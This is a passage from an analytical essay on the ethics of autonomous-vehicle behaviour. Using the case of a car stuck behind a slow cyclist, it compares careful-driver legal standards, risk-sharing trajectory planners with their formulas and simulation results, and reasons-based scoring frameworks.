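Lists of behaviours can cover choices like these too. The Department for Transport reports that two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework for autonomous vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard for automated lane keeping based on a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners. A Chinese method breaks compliance with traffic rules down much further, into 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic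 Rule Compliance*.

The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but not certain. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short driving test because someone who handles a roundabout well can usually also recognise a horse on the road. Software, however, may pass hundreds of checks and then fail at something no human would find difficult, so a list of behaviours must be supplemented with simulations and monitoring on the road.

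### Imitating drivers and imitating careful drivers

A vehicle that learns from human driving does not automatically learn careful driving. In a basic form of imitation learning, engineers train a network $\pi$ to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \,\lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the human driver did, $\pi(s_i)$ is what the network would do, and $w_i$ is the example's weight. If every weight is 1, the network imitates drivers as they are. Suppose that in identical situations, 60 of 100 drivers pass a cyclist with a gap of 1 metre and 40 leave 1.6 metres. With equal weights, the network would learn to leave the average, 1.24 metres. If the engineers gave the closer passes a weight of zero, it would learn to leave 1.6 metres.

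The draft British principles favour the second method. Data from human drivers should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers. The NAVSIM benchmark does the opposite when it waives a penalty because the recorded human driver committed the same fault.

Filtering the data is difficult. The drivers who left 1.6 metres may simply have been on wider roads. On a narrow road, the careful drivers may be those who never overtook, so a dataset of good overtaking manoeuvres would leave out the best examples. Careful drivers also rarely get into trouble, so their trips contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Developers can fill this gap with simulated emergencies, but they then have to decide for themselves what a careful driver would do.

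Gerdes objects to what some in the industry call naturalistic driving, in which an autonomous vehicle speeds whenever the humans around it do. This has no legal basis, and a company that did it could hardly claim to follow the law. One argument for it is that a car driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic may provoke risky overtaking. But that seems a better reason to enforce or change the speed limit than to let a company decide which limits to obey.

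### When a careful driver may cross the line

The Highway Code covers the cyclist case fairly directly. Drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and more at higher speeds. If they can't leave that much room, they should wait behind. If the cyclist takes up the first metre of the lane and the car is 2 metres wide, a 1.5-metre gap requires a lane 4.5 metres wide. Many lanes are about a metre narrower than that, so a driver following the Code could not overtake without leaving the lane.

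The Code also forbids crossing the solid line. It makes an exception for overtaking cyclists travelling at 10 mph or less when the road is clear, but this cyclist is going 2 km/h faster than that. The car should therefore follow the cyclist, and applying the Code doesn't require calculating anyone's risk.

Many drivers who think of themselves as careful would probably ignore the 2 km/h difference and cross once they could see that the road was clear. They are not the model in the British draft, because its careful drivers obey traffic rules. In this case the exception's speed limit makes no difference, because the car can't see far enough. Suppose overtaking takes 6 seconds at an average of 40 km/h. The car would cover 67 metres and an oncoming car at 50 km/h would cover 83, so the driver would need a clear view of at least 150 metres. Without that view, a careful driver would stay behind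 even a cyclist doing 10 km/h.

Gerdes's exception for avoiding a collision would apply if the cyclist fell in front of the car and the opposite lane was visibly empty. It would also apply if a truck was about to hit the car from behind and crossing the line was the only safe way to avoid it. It would not apply just because following a cyclist carries some background risk of a rear-end crash. If it did, the exception would apply on nearly every trip and the solid line would restrict drivers very little.

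On this view, saving time does not justify crossing a solid line illegally, whether it helps one passenger or a long queue. The Act is slightly more flexible, since it counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low". This allows for occasional errors and emergencies, but a fleet that crossed solid lines whenever a cyclist was slow would be breaking the law as a policy. If the rule is too strict, it would be better for legislators to raise the 10 mph threshold, which would also help human drivers.

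### Whether the standard is too vague or too low

The car industry mainly complains that nobody can measure a competent and careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade group, told regulators that the draft global rules neither define the baseline nor explain how a manufacturer could show that its vehicle meets it. It also objected to the absolute requirement that a vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions", since sensors can be blocked and stopping takes time. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the British draft but also wants clear definitions and objective metrics. Participants in British public workshops found the phrase "competent and careful driver" somewhat ambiguous too.

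Courts have applied similar words to human drivers for decades without a formula, but this reply is only partly convincing. A court looks at one driver after the event, while a developer has to know in advance how a car should carry out millions of manoeuvres. Under the proposed UN guidance, the manufacturer would explain how it interprets the standard, which gives it considerable influence over the moral standard its own cars are judged against. That influence matters less if the authority reviewing the safety case is able and willing to reject a convenient interpretation.

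The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would rather build future American rules around the absence of unreasonable risk, with measurable criteria based on particular scenarios. The scenarios would help, but "unreasonable risk", which some respondents to the Department for Transport called too vague to use, is no clearer than "careful driver". People can at least picture a careful driver. An examiner can watch a car pass a cyclist and judge whether a good driver would have left more room, but few people have a sense of how many injuries per 100,000 passes would be unreasonable.

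Other critics accept that the standard is clear enough but think it is too low. Autonomous vehicles don't get tired or drunk, and may detect hazards sooner than any human. Several respondents to the department compared them with trains and aircraft, which the public holds to far stricter safety standards. In the stopping-distance example, a vehicle that could stop in 17 metres but waited a full second before braking and hit the pedestrian at 22 km/h would match the reference driver, yet nobody would call its behaviour acceptable.

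The department replies that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules could delay vehicles that would save lives. When the department asked how a better-than-careful driver would behave, many answers described the same behaviours as before.

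Gerdes's version of the duty of care answers the objection better because it requires a car to use its full capabilities to avoid a collision. A vehicle that can react in 0.2 seconds must do so, and the human benchmark is only a minimum. The draft British statement also describes its standard as a minimum, but it does not explicitly require manufacturers to exceed it when they can. Adding that requirement would answer much of the objection without having to define a superhuman driver.

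### Where the law is silent

The hardest objection concerns choices that the law leaves open. The Highway Code has unusually specific rules for passing cyclists, but none for how far a car should edge into a busy junction or how long it should wait for a pedestrian who seems undecided. Two drivers can make different choices in these situations and both be careful. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that even the written rules often call for judgement, and that in the United States they vary between states and localities.

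The duty of care covers whatever the specific rules leave out, as defenders can point out. But reasonable care partly means weighing the danger to one person against the burden of avoiding it, and the duty doesn't specify how much weight a planner should give each. Developers could take the weights from careful drivers' habits, but those habits may favour drivers. For example, a motorist who has never cycled may sincerely believe they have left a cyclist plenty of room when the cyclist finds the gap frightening.

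Traffic law can have the same bias, since legislators answer to a public in which regular cyclists are usually a minority. The strongest argument for the standard's legitimacy is that everyone already lives under these rules, but that argument is weaker for the people the rules have always treated worst.

The British draft includes an instruction meant to correct for this: manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate". Most people would apply the word to squeezing past, which puts nearly all the danger on the cyclist. Crossing the line where the law allows it is harder to judge, because it spreads smaller increases in risk over the cyclist, the passenger and an oncoming driver to save less than a minute. Whether that is proportionate depends on how people ought to share the risks of traffic, which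 neither the Highway Code nor the habits of good drivers can settle.

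## The case for sharing risk fairly

A driver can obey every traffic rule and still decide, many times on a single trip, who is put at risk. When a car drives between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving left endangers the car's passenger, because the truck is much heavier. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* to argue that designers should ask how much risk each person bears, rather than whom a car should hit.

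Every choice of lane position, speed or following distance raises the question of how to share risk. Driving faster past a row of parked cars saves the passenger time but increases the danger to anyone who steps out between them. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, conclude that every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes risk.

The ethics of risk concerns when it is right to expose people to a chance of harm. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm to a given person. This approach has an advantage over theories built on trolley cases because it measures both routine conflicts and crashes on one scale. For example, a certain death has a probability of 1 and the greatest possible severity, while a close pass has a small probability of serious injury.

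Companies have a reason to shift risk away from their customers. A 2014 Google patent describes how a car might choose its position in the lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) warns that if carmakers put passengers first, crashes between trucks and autonomous cars could decline faster than other kinds. European regulators dealt with a similar problem when they banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, after studies found that the bars increased the risk to vulnerable road users. Software is harder to regulate because a biased cost function isn't visible from the outside of the car.

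### What the European expert group recommended

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the group regarded dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and recommended handling them with shared ethical principles for distributing risk, so a car would need no separate rule for choosing victims. The group also wanted to correct inequalities in vulnerability and to protect cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users about as well as everyone else.

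Similar protection requires more than equal treatment. A cyclist suffers far more than a van driver in the same collision, so a car that gives both the same gap exposes the cyclist to more risk. To even this out, the car has to give the cyclist more room or pass more slowly, which delays other people or puts them at more risk. There is a good argument that motorists should accept that delay or risk, because cyclists and pedestrians create very little of the danger they face. Without motor vehicles there would be hardly any road deaths. But a planner needs a number for how much delay or extra risk motorists should accept, and the principle doesn't provide one.

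### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tried to supply such numbers. They proposed a set of formulas in 2021. Three of the researchers then built a working planner, which they described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

The planner repeats a cycle throughout a trip. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by varying the car's sideways position and target speed. A neural network predicts where every other road user will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The collision probability $p$ is the share of that distribution that falls within the space the car would occupy.

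The planner then estimates the harm $H$ to each person on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If road user $A$ collides with road user $B$, the change for $A$ is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{1+m_A/m_B}$$

where $m$ stands for mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a cyclist doing 18 km/h from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg together. The cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A second formula turns the change in speed into a probability of serious injury:

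$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people with and without a protective shell, and left out age, gender and property damage. The coefficient $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. A person's risk under trajectory $u$ is the highest value of $p \times H$ within the two seconds.

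Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into classes. The best class contains those that the car can physically follow, that avoid a predicted collision and that stay below a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. Within the best class available, the planner compares trajectories using four terms. With $n$ people involved, and $R_i$ and $H_i$ as the risk and harm to person $i$, they are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

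$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_iR_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people. $J_M$ accounts for the worst-off person using the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma$ shrinks this figure so that it doesn't outweigh the others.

$J_R$ gives a discount for responsibility. If someone breaks a traffic rule, $r_i$ rises above 0 and the planner gives that person's risk less weight. It always stays below 1, so the planner never ignores anyone completely and has no reason to endanger a rule-breaker for its own sake. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small value of $r_i$ whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The combined cost is

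$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

If at least one trajectory stays below the ceiling, the planner adds costs for delay and discomfort. Otherwise it minimises $J_{\text{risk}}$ alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each leads to absurd choices on its own. Minimising total risk can put all the risk on one person. Equalising risk means choosing the certain deaths of two people over a 1% chance that one of them suffers a slight injury. Avoiding the worst injury can mean subjecting a whole crowd to a certain harm of 0.99 to spare one person a 1% chance of a harm of 1.

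### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others designed to be especially dangerous. The weights were 53% for total risk, 12% for equality and 35% for the worst-off, which were the averages from an online survey. Geisslinger compared the planner with a selfish one that counted only the risk to its own car and a standard one that had no risk terms. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest possible injury.

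| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner caused slightly more harm to its own occupants but less than half as much to vulnerable road users. This is good evidence that self-protection increases the harm to cyclists and pedestrians, and that correcting it adds little harm to passengers.

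The evidence for the fairness terms is much weaker. Minimising total risk alone produced almost the same results as the combination, with slightly less harm overall, so most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk at all. On its own, the worst-off term caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did. The equality term protected them best but was much worse for the car's occupants.

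These totals come from a small number of crashes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. That made it impossible to test the responsibility term, which matters most when people can adapt to each other.

### The cyclist case, term by term

The terms are easier to judge in the case of the slow cyclist. Following the cyclist carries a risk per 100,000 passes of 0.5 each for the cyclist and the passenger, and none for the oncoming driver. Squeezing past carries a risk of 2.5 for the cyclist and none for the other two. Crossing the line carries a risk of 1 for each of the three. The worst-off term also needs the worst injury each option could cause. Suppose this is 0.2 for following, 0.4 for squeezing past and 0.5 for crossing, which could end in a head-on crash. Raising these injury figures to the power of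 16 brings them into the same range as the other terms.

| Cost per 100,000 passes | Follow | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, $J_B$ | **0.33** | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Inequality, $J_E$ | 0.33 | 1.67 | **0** |
| Worst injury, $J_M$ | **0.00** | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| All three, survey weights | **0.22** | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| All three, equal weights | **0.22** | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For squeezing past, the survey weights give 0.53 × 2.5/3 + 0.12 × 5/3 + 0.35 × 0.04, or about 0.66. The car follows under either set of weights. If only inequality counted, it would cross the line, because that option exposes all three people to the same risk, even though it has the highest total.

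The harm totals must also include delay. If each minute of delay adds $d$, the total is $0.22 + d$ for following and $1.06 + d/12$ for crossing with the survey weights, while squeezing past stays at 0.66. The car chooses the lowest total, so it follows if $d$ is below 0.44 and squeezes past if $d$ is higher. A ceiling of 2 injuries per 100,000 passes for any one person would rule out squeezing past. The car would then follow if $d$ were below 0.92 and cross the line if $d$ were higher.

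The definition of "worst-off" matters more than the choice between these two sets of weights. Leben's maximin algorithm accounts for how likely each person is to be harmed, whereas $J_M$ ignores probability. If $J_M$ were the highest individual risk instead of the worst injury, its values would be 0.5, 2.5 and 1, and the totals with the survey weights would be 0.39, 1.52 and 0.88. The car would still begin by following, but once $d$ exceeded 0.53 it would cross the line and give the cyclist more room, instead of squeezing past as it does when $J_M$ is the worst injury.

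The responsibility term can also work against the cyclist. If the planner sets $r$ at 0.5 because the cyclist has no lights, the discount reduces the cost of squeezing past by 0.22 and the cost of following by only 0.04, so the car squeezes past once $d$ exceeds 0.26 instead of 0.44. The designers reasonably wanted to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, but that aim hardly justifies passing an unlit cyclist more closely to save time. A car also can't determine why someone broke a rule, and the designers acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one running for their life.

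None of the terms penalizes crossing a solid line. A company would have to add traffic law as a separate filter, which would rule out crossing here however the terms are weighted.

### Seeing the risk from the other side

The next notable planner appeared in February 2026, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. The paper criticises the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the autonomous car's viewpoint. This is a good criticism, because a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot has a clear view of that driver, who may not know the car is there. The paper also says the Munich planner ignores differences in severity. This seems unfair, since the Munich planner's harm model gives a cyclist and a car occupant very different figures for the same collision.

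The new planner estimates two risks for every possible collision. One uses the car's uncertainty about where the other road user will go, and the other uses that road user's presumed uncertainty about the car. The researchers then compared three cost functions. The egoistic one counts only the risks from the car's viewpoint, the altruistic one counts only the risks from everybody else's, and the collective one is the average of the two:

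$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{egoistic}} + J_{\text{altruistic}}}{2}$$

They used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, assuming that other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about the car. With the collective planner, the car's own risk cost was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than with the egoistic one, but the risk cost for each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

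In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped and let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less sure what it would do. Driving this way barely slowed the collective car at the T-junctions, where it covered about 52 metres on average, within about 1% of the egoistic car's distance.

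The collective cost adds up everyone's risk, so it is closer to minimising total risk than to sharing it fairly. With the risks used in the cyclist case, it would rank following first and squeezing past second. The egoistic planner would squeeze past, like a car with its ethical knob set to egoist. The new element is the cyclist's uncertainty. A cyclist who hasn't heard the car can't predict what it will do, which raises the altruistic and collective costs of passing closely.

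Whether a planner should count this as risk is debatable. A frightened cyclist may swerve, which creates real danger. But the simulated road users never reacted, so the study could not show that unpredictability led to more crashes. The researchers also set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. The results show how a car could take other people's viewpoints into account, but not yet that it can estimate them reliably.

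### Ranking goals instead of adding them

The Munich and collective planners both use weighted sums, so saving enough time can outweigh almost any risk that a ceiling does not rule out. Wang and colleagues instead used lexicographic optimisation in a 2020 planner, which ranks goals in strict order. It satisfies the most important goal as far as possible and uses lower goals only to break ties. If safety ranks above time, the car stays behind the cyclist however long the queue becomes.

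Strict ranking means designers don't have to decide how much time or comfort an injury is worth. But two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk, so time and comfort would hardly ever count. Designers can treat small differences in risk as ties, but the cutoff for "small" then acts as a weight. The Munich planner is already a compromise between the two methods, since it applies the ceiling first and then uses the weighted sum to choose among the remaining trajectories.

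Engineers can also build a risk limit into a system that learns by trial and error if they reward progress only while risk stays within the limit. Such limits often apply to average risk over many trips. That average can be low even if the system exposes a few cyclists to high risk, so protecting each person would also require an individual limit.

### Who sets the weights

The designers of the Munich planner left its weights and ceiling open. They hope for a social consensus among all road users, and suggest that countries or even individuals might want different settings. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can contradict each other. They conflict in the cyclist case, where equality favours crossing the line and the other two terms count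 most heavily against it.

Contradiction alone is not a serious objection, because the weights are meant to settle such conflicts. It is harder to explain why anyone should accept the result, since a person who believes in maximin would not want it to count for only 35% of the decision. The weighted sum is better understood as a political compromise, like a budget that gives every party something. It is therefore legitimate only if the right people negotiated it, and a survey average is a poor substitute for that negotiation. Most of the 247 people behind the survey weights were men, and people over 40 were underrepresented.

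Supporters can reply that every planner has weights and that these at least are open to inspection. Geisslinger found that a selfish planner and a fair one choose almost the same trajectory in most situations, although the harm they cause differs clearly over 2,000 scenarios. A regulator who followed one of these cars for a day would therefore probably not notice which planner it had. To find out, the regulator would need access to the cost function or a very large set of simulations.

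### How far to trust the numbers

A rule for sharing risk fairly depends on accurate estimates of risk. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in detecting them or for what a parked van may hide. It also calculates only the risk of collisions with its own car, leaving out the danger that a cyclist faces from all the other traffic. A distribution that is equal in its calculation may therefore be very unequal for the cyclist.

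The predictions can be poor. Researchers in the 2026 study used a prediction network from Geisslinger's team and noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements, with too much confidence in the first moments. In such cases, they replaced its prediction with one that assumed constant speed and rate of turn.

Errors like these could change the car's decision. Squeezing past the cyclist carries 2.5 times as much total risk as following, so a car that underestimated the danger of squeezing past by a factor of three would rank it as the safest option.

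Defenders can point out that human drivers don't calculate risks at all, and that an error affecting every option equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Companies could also check their estimates against the experience of a large fleet. After millions of close passes, an estimate three times too low would be obvious from the number of injuries. Companies shouldn't wait for injuries to reveal such errors, so they would have to test their estimates against existing crash records first and leave a generous margin where the records are thin.

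### Whether a ceiling stops the car

A strict enough risk ceiling could leave a car unable to go anywhere, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. The Munich planner avoids this by setting the ceiling aside when no trajectory meets it and choosing the lowest-risk trajectory available.

Geisslinger's example resembles the cyclist case. A car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a ceiling, the car overtook because the planner's penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the risk. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stayed behind. Across the 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 15.2 without a ceiling to 12.0 with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, but rose again to 12.7 when the ceiling was ten times stricter. Average speed hardly changed as the ceiling became stricter, so the cars did not freeze. This is weak evidence about real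 roads, however, because the simulated traffic never reacted, so slowing down or stopping could itself lead to a crash.

The short planning horizon is a more serious weakness. Overtaking the cyclist takes about six seconds, but the planner plans only two seconds ahead, so the car might pull out before the planner has assessed the most dangerous part of the manoeuvre. Geisslinger found that a one-second horizon was too short to assess the risks of overtaking the scooter.

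A ceiling on each two-second plan also doesn't limit risks that build up slowly. Following the cyclist for a minute exposes them to a risk of 0.5 per 100,000, or less than 0.02 in any two seconds. After ten minutes the total would be 5, twice the risk of squeezing past, but no single plan would have come near a ceiling of 1. Designers could fix this by limiting the risk to each person over a whole encounter. The car would then need a way to end an encounter that had gone on too long, perhaps by pulling over for a moment.

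### Equal risks and unequal benefits

Equal risk may still be unfair if only one person benefits. Crossing the line scores perfectly on the equality term. Compared with following, the passenger accepts 0.5 more risk and saves 55 seconds. The cyclist's risk also rises by 0.5, and the oncoming driver's rises from 0 to 1, but neither saves any time.

One reply is that people take turns imposing risk, since the oncoming driver will want to overtake a cyclist on another day. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This is a good answer to the oncoming driver but a weaker one to people who never travel by car, because they bear the risks of other people's overtaking and save no time in return.

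The responsibility term is another possible reply, since it accounts for the danger that motor vehicles bring into traffic. But it treats everyone in a car alike. If the passenger and the oncoming driver each had an $r$ of 0.1, the cost of crossing would fall from 1.06 to 1.03. The planner would be slightly more likely to endanger the oncoming driver, even though that driver did nothing except drive a car.

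It would make more sense to give extra weight to risks for people who gain nothing from a manoeuvre. If their risks counted double, the total would rise from 1 to 1.5 for following, from 2.5 to 5 for squeezing past and from 3 to 5 for crossing the line. This would strengthen the case for staying behind the cyclist, and squeezing past would no longer have a lower total than crossing the line. But somebody would have to explain to the passenger why the factor should be two rather than one and a half or ten, and that choice can't be derived from the risk figures.

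## The case for answering to the reasons of everyone affected

A formula for sharing risk leaves out much of what people on the road care about. A cyclist may hate having a car close behind for a minute, even if the danger is slight. The passenger may be late for a meeting, and the authority that painted a solid line wants drivers to respect it. Some researchers conclude that no single theory or rulebook fits everyday driving. In their view, a vehicle acts rightly when it responds to the reasons of everyone it affects, including people who are not on the road, such as lawmakers.

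*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that shows the attraction of this idea. A Tesla running a test version of the company's supervised driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver ahead broke the rule and overtook. The Tesla's behaviour fully met the lawmaker's concerns but none of the passenger's, and the cyclist may not have liked it either. People tend to handle such situations by asking what a rule is for. For example, a driver who mounts the kerb to let an ambulance past breaks the law but arguably serves the common good.

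The approach also has a good claim to legitimacy, because each person affected can find their own concern among those that shaped the car's behaviour. But the car may consider a cyclist's concern and still squeeze past, so a lot depends on how it weighs competing reasons.

### Control without anyone at the wheel

This approach is based on the theory of meaningful human control. The idea came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill civilians and leave nobody to answer for it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven developed it into a general theory in 2018. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) summarises its two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace responsibility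 for that behaviour to at least one human.

A car can be under control in this sense without anyone steering, as long as it would behave differently if the reasons were different, for instance by leaving a wider gap when a cyclist starts to wobble. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses this idea to test whether the decisions of vision-language models that drive cars respond in a systematic and understandable way to explicit human reasons.

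Suryana and colleagues use "reasons" to mean considerations that justify an action, rather than whatever motivates someone to do it. A driver's irritation may explain why they overtook a cyclist, but it doesn't justify overtaking.

### What the experts wanted the car to consider

The Delft researchers interviewed 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. The reasons in their answers fall into thirteen categories. Four concern the results of a trip: safety, efficiency, comfort and environmental responsibility. Six concern the car's relations with people and society: compliance with the law, social legitimacy (driving courteously and as others expect), fairness, acceptance by users and the public, adaptation to local norms, and management of interactions with other road users. The last three are continuous control of the vehicle, vigilance of the driver or system, and handover of control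 to a human. Vigilance and handover matter mostly in cars that need a backup human driver.

The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels. Moral reasons concern principles and social norms; strategic reasons, the trip as a whole; tactical reasons, manoeuvres such as overtaking; and operational reasons, braking, steering and monitoring. The same category of reason can appear at several levels. For example, lawmakers expect the car to follow traffic rules as a moral baseline, other road users expect it to behave like a predictable good driver, and its designers should make it log incidents such as red-light violations.

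The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, which vehicles may not cross. The passenger was going to an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe place to pass was visible. The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts also volunteered what the car should do. Only one, the sole specialist in automated vehicle law, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, because staying behind would disrupt traffic, increase emissions, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist uncomfortable. One expert considered overtaking risky, while another thought holding up the traffic was riskier.

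The researchers derived an order of priority from these answers. Safety comes first and is non-negotiable. Efficiency, comfort, smooth interaction and public acceptance come second, and experts usually mentioned them alongside safety. Legal compliance is conditional, because many experts would set it aside when it conflicted with other goals. Under the resulting guidelines, a car should always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it only in a carefully limited way when obedience would defeat more important values and safety is "fully maintained".

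This order is the researchers' interpretation, since the questions they analysed asked for predictions rather than a ranking of the reasons. The experts were also speaking on behalf of passengers, cyclists and regulators. Cyclists themselves might have been less accepting of cars that overtake illegally for their comfort.

In the cyclist case, the guidelines favour following. The car can't see far enough to rule out an oncoming vehicle, and crossing the line carries three times the total risk of following, so crossing would not fully maintain safety. If the car could see that the road was clear, the guidelines might well allow it to cross the line and overtake the cyclist, who is riding at 18 km/h, but the Highway Code would still forbid it.

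### Turning reasons into scores

The scoring framework of Suryana and colleagues makes the idea precise enough for a computer to apply. It lists the people affected, here a policymaker, the driver or passenger, and the cyclist, and assigns each a function that rates the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 at every moment.

The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane and $e^{-0.2x}$ when it is $x$ metres over the centre line. The passenger's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres behind the cyclist, and then falls as $e^{-0.2(t-10)}$, where $t$ is the number of seconds spent within that distance. The cyclist's score is the product of two factors. The first is $e^{-0.2(8-d)}$ when the car is $d$ metres away and $d$ is less than 8. The second is $e^{-0.2(t-5)}$ once the car has been within 8 metres for more than 5 seconds, where $t$ is now the time spent within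 8 metres. These thresholds come from the companion program that Suryana and colleagues wrote to supervise a planner, and are based on studies of cyclists and drivers.

The framework next averages each person's score over the whole trajectory, which gives $F_i(T)$ for person $i$ and trajectory $T$. It then combines the averages:

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_iF_i(T)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and set how much each person's reasons count. The factor $B(w)$ penalises lopsided weights:

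$$B(w)=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $w_i^*$ is the ideal weight, normally the same for everyone. $B$ is 1 when the weights are ideal and 0 when somebody's weight is zero. If the passenger gets 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, the formula gives about 0.40. (The paper's figure of 0.487 leaves out the denominator.)

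The researchers added this factor to stop designers from excluding anyone, but it protects people less than it seems to. $B$ depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change their ranking. If a company gave the cyclist a weight of 1%, the car would make the same choice with $B$ as without it. The factor would be more useful as a warning to regulators, who could refuse to approve any car whose $B$ fell below, say, 0.8.

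Suryana and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, lanes 3.5 metres wide and no oncoming traffic. Once a score fell below 0.7, the planner produced four options: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake, which briefly entered the opposite lane, scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Near some boundaries, a small change in the weights switched the car to a different manoeuvre.

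The simulation shows that the method works as a calculation, but not that the winning manoeuvre was the right one, because no cyclists, passengers or policymakers judged the results.

### The scores in the cyclist case

The same functions can rate the options in the cyclist case. The table covers the 30 seconds after the car reaches the cyclist and gives all three people equal weight. It assumes that the car passes at 40 km/h and that leaving a 1.5-metre gap puts it 1 metre over the line for 4 seconds.

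| Option | Policymaker | Passenger | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 metres behind | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Follow 13 metres behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Squeeze past with a 0.5-metre gap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross the line with a 1.5-metre gap | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

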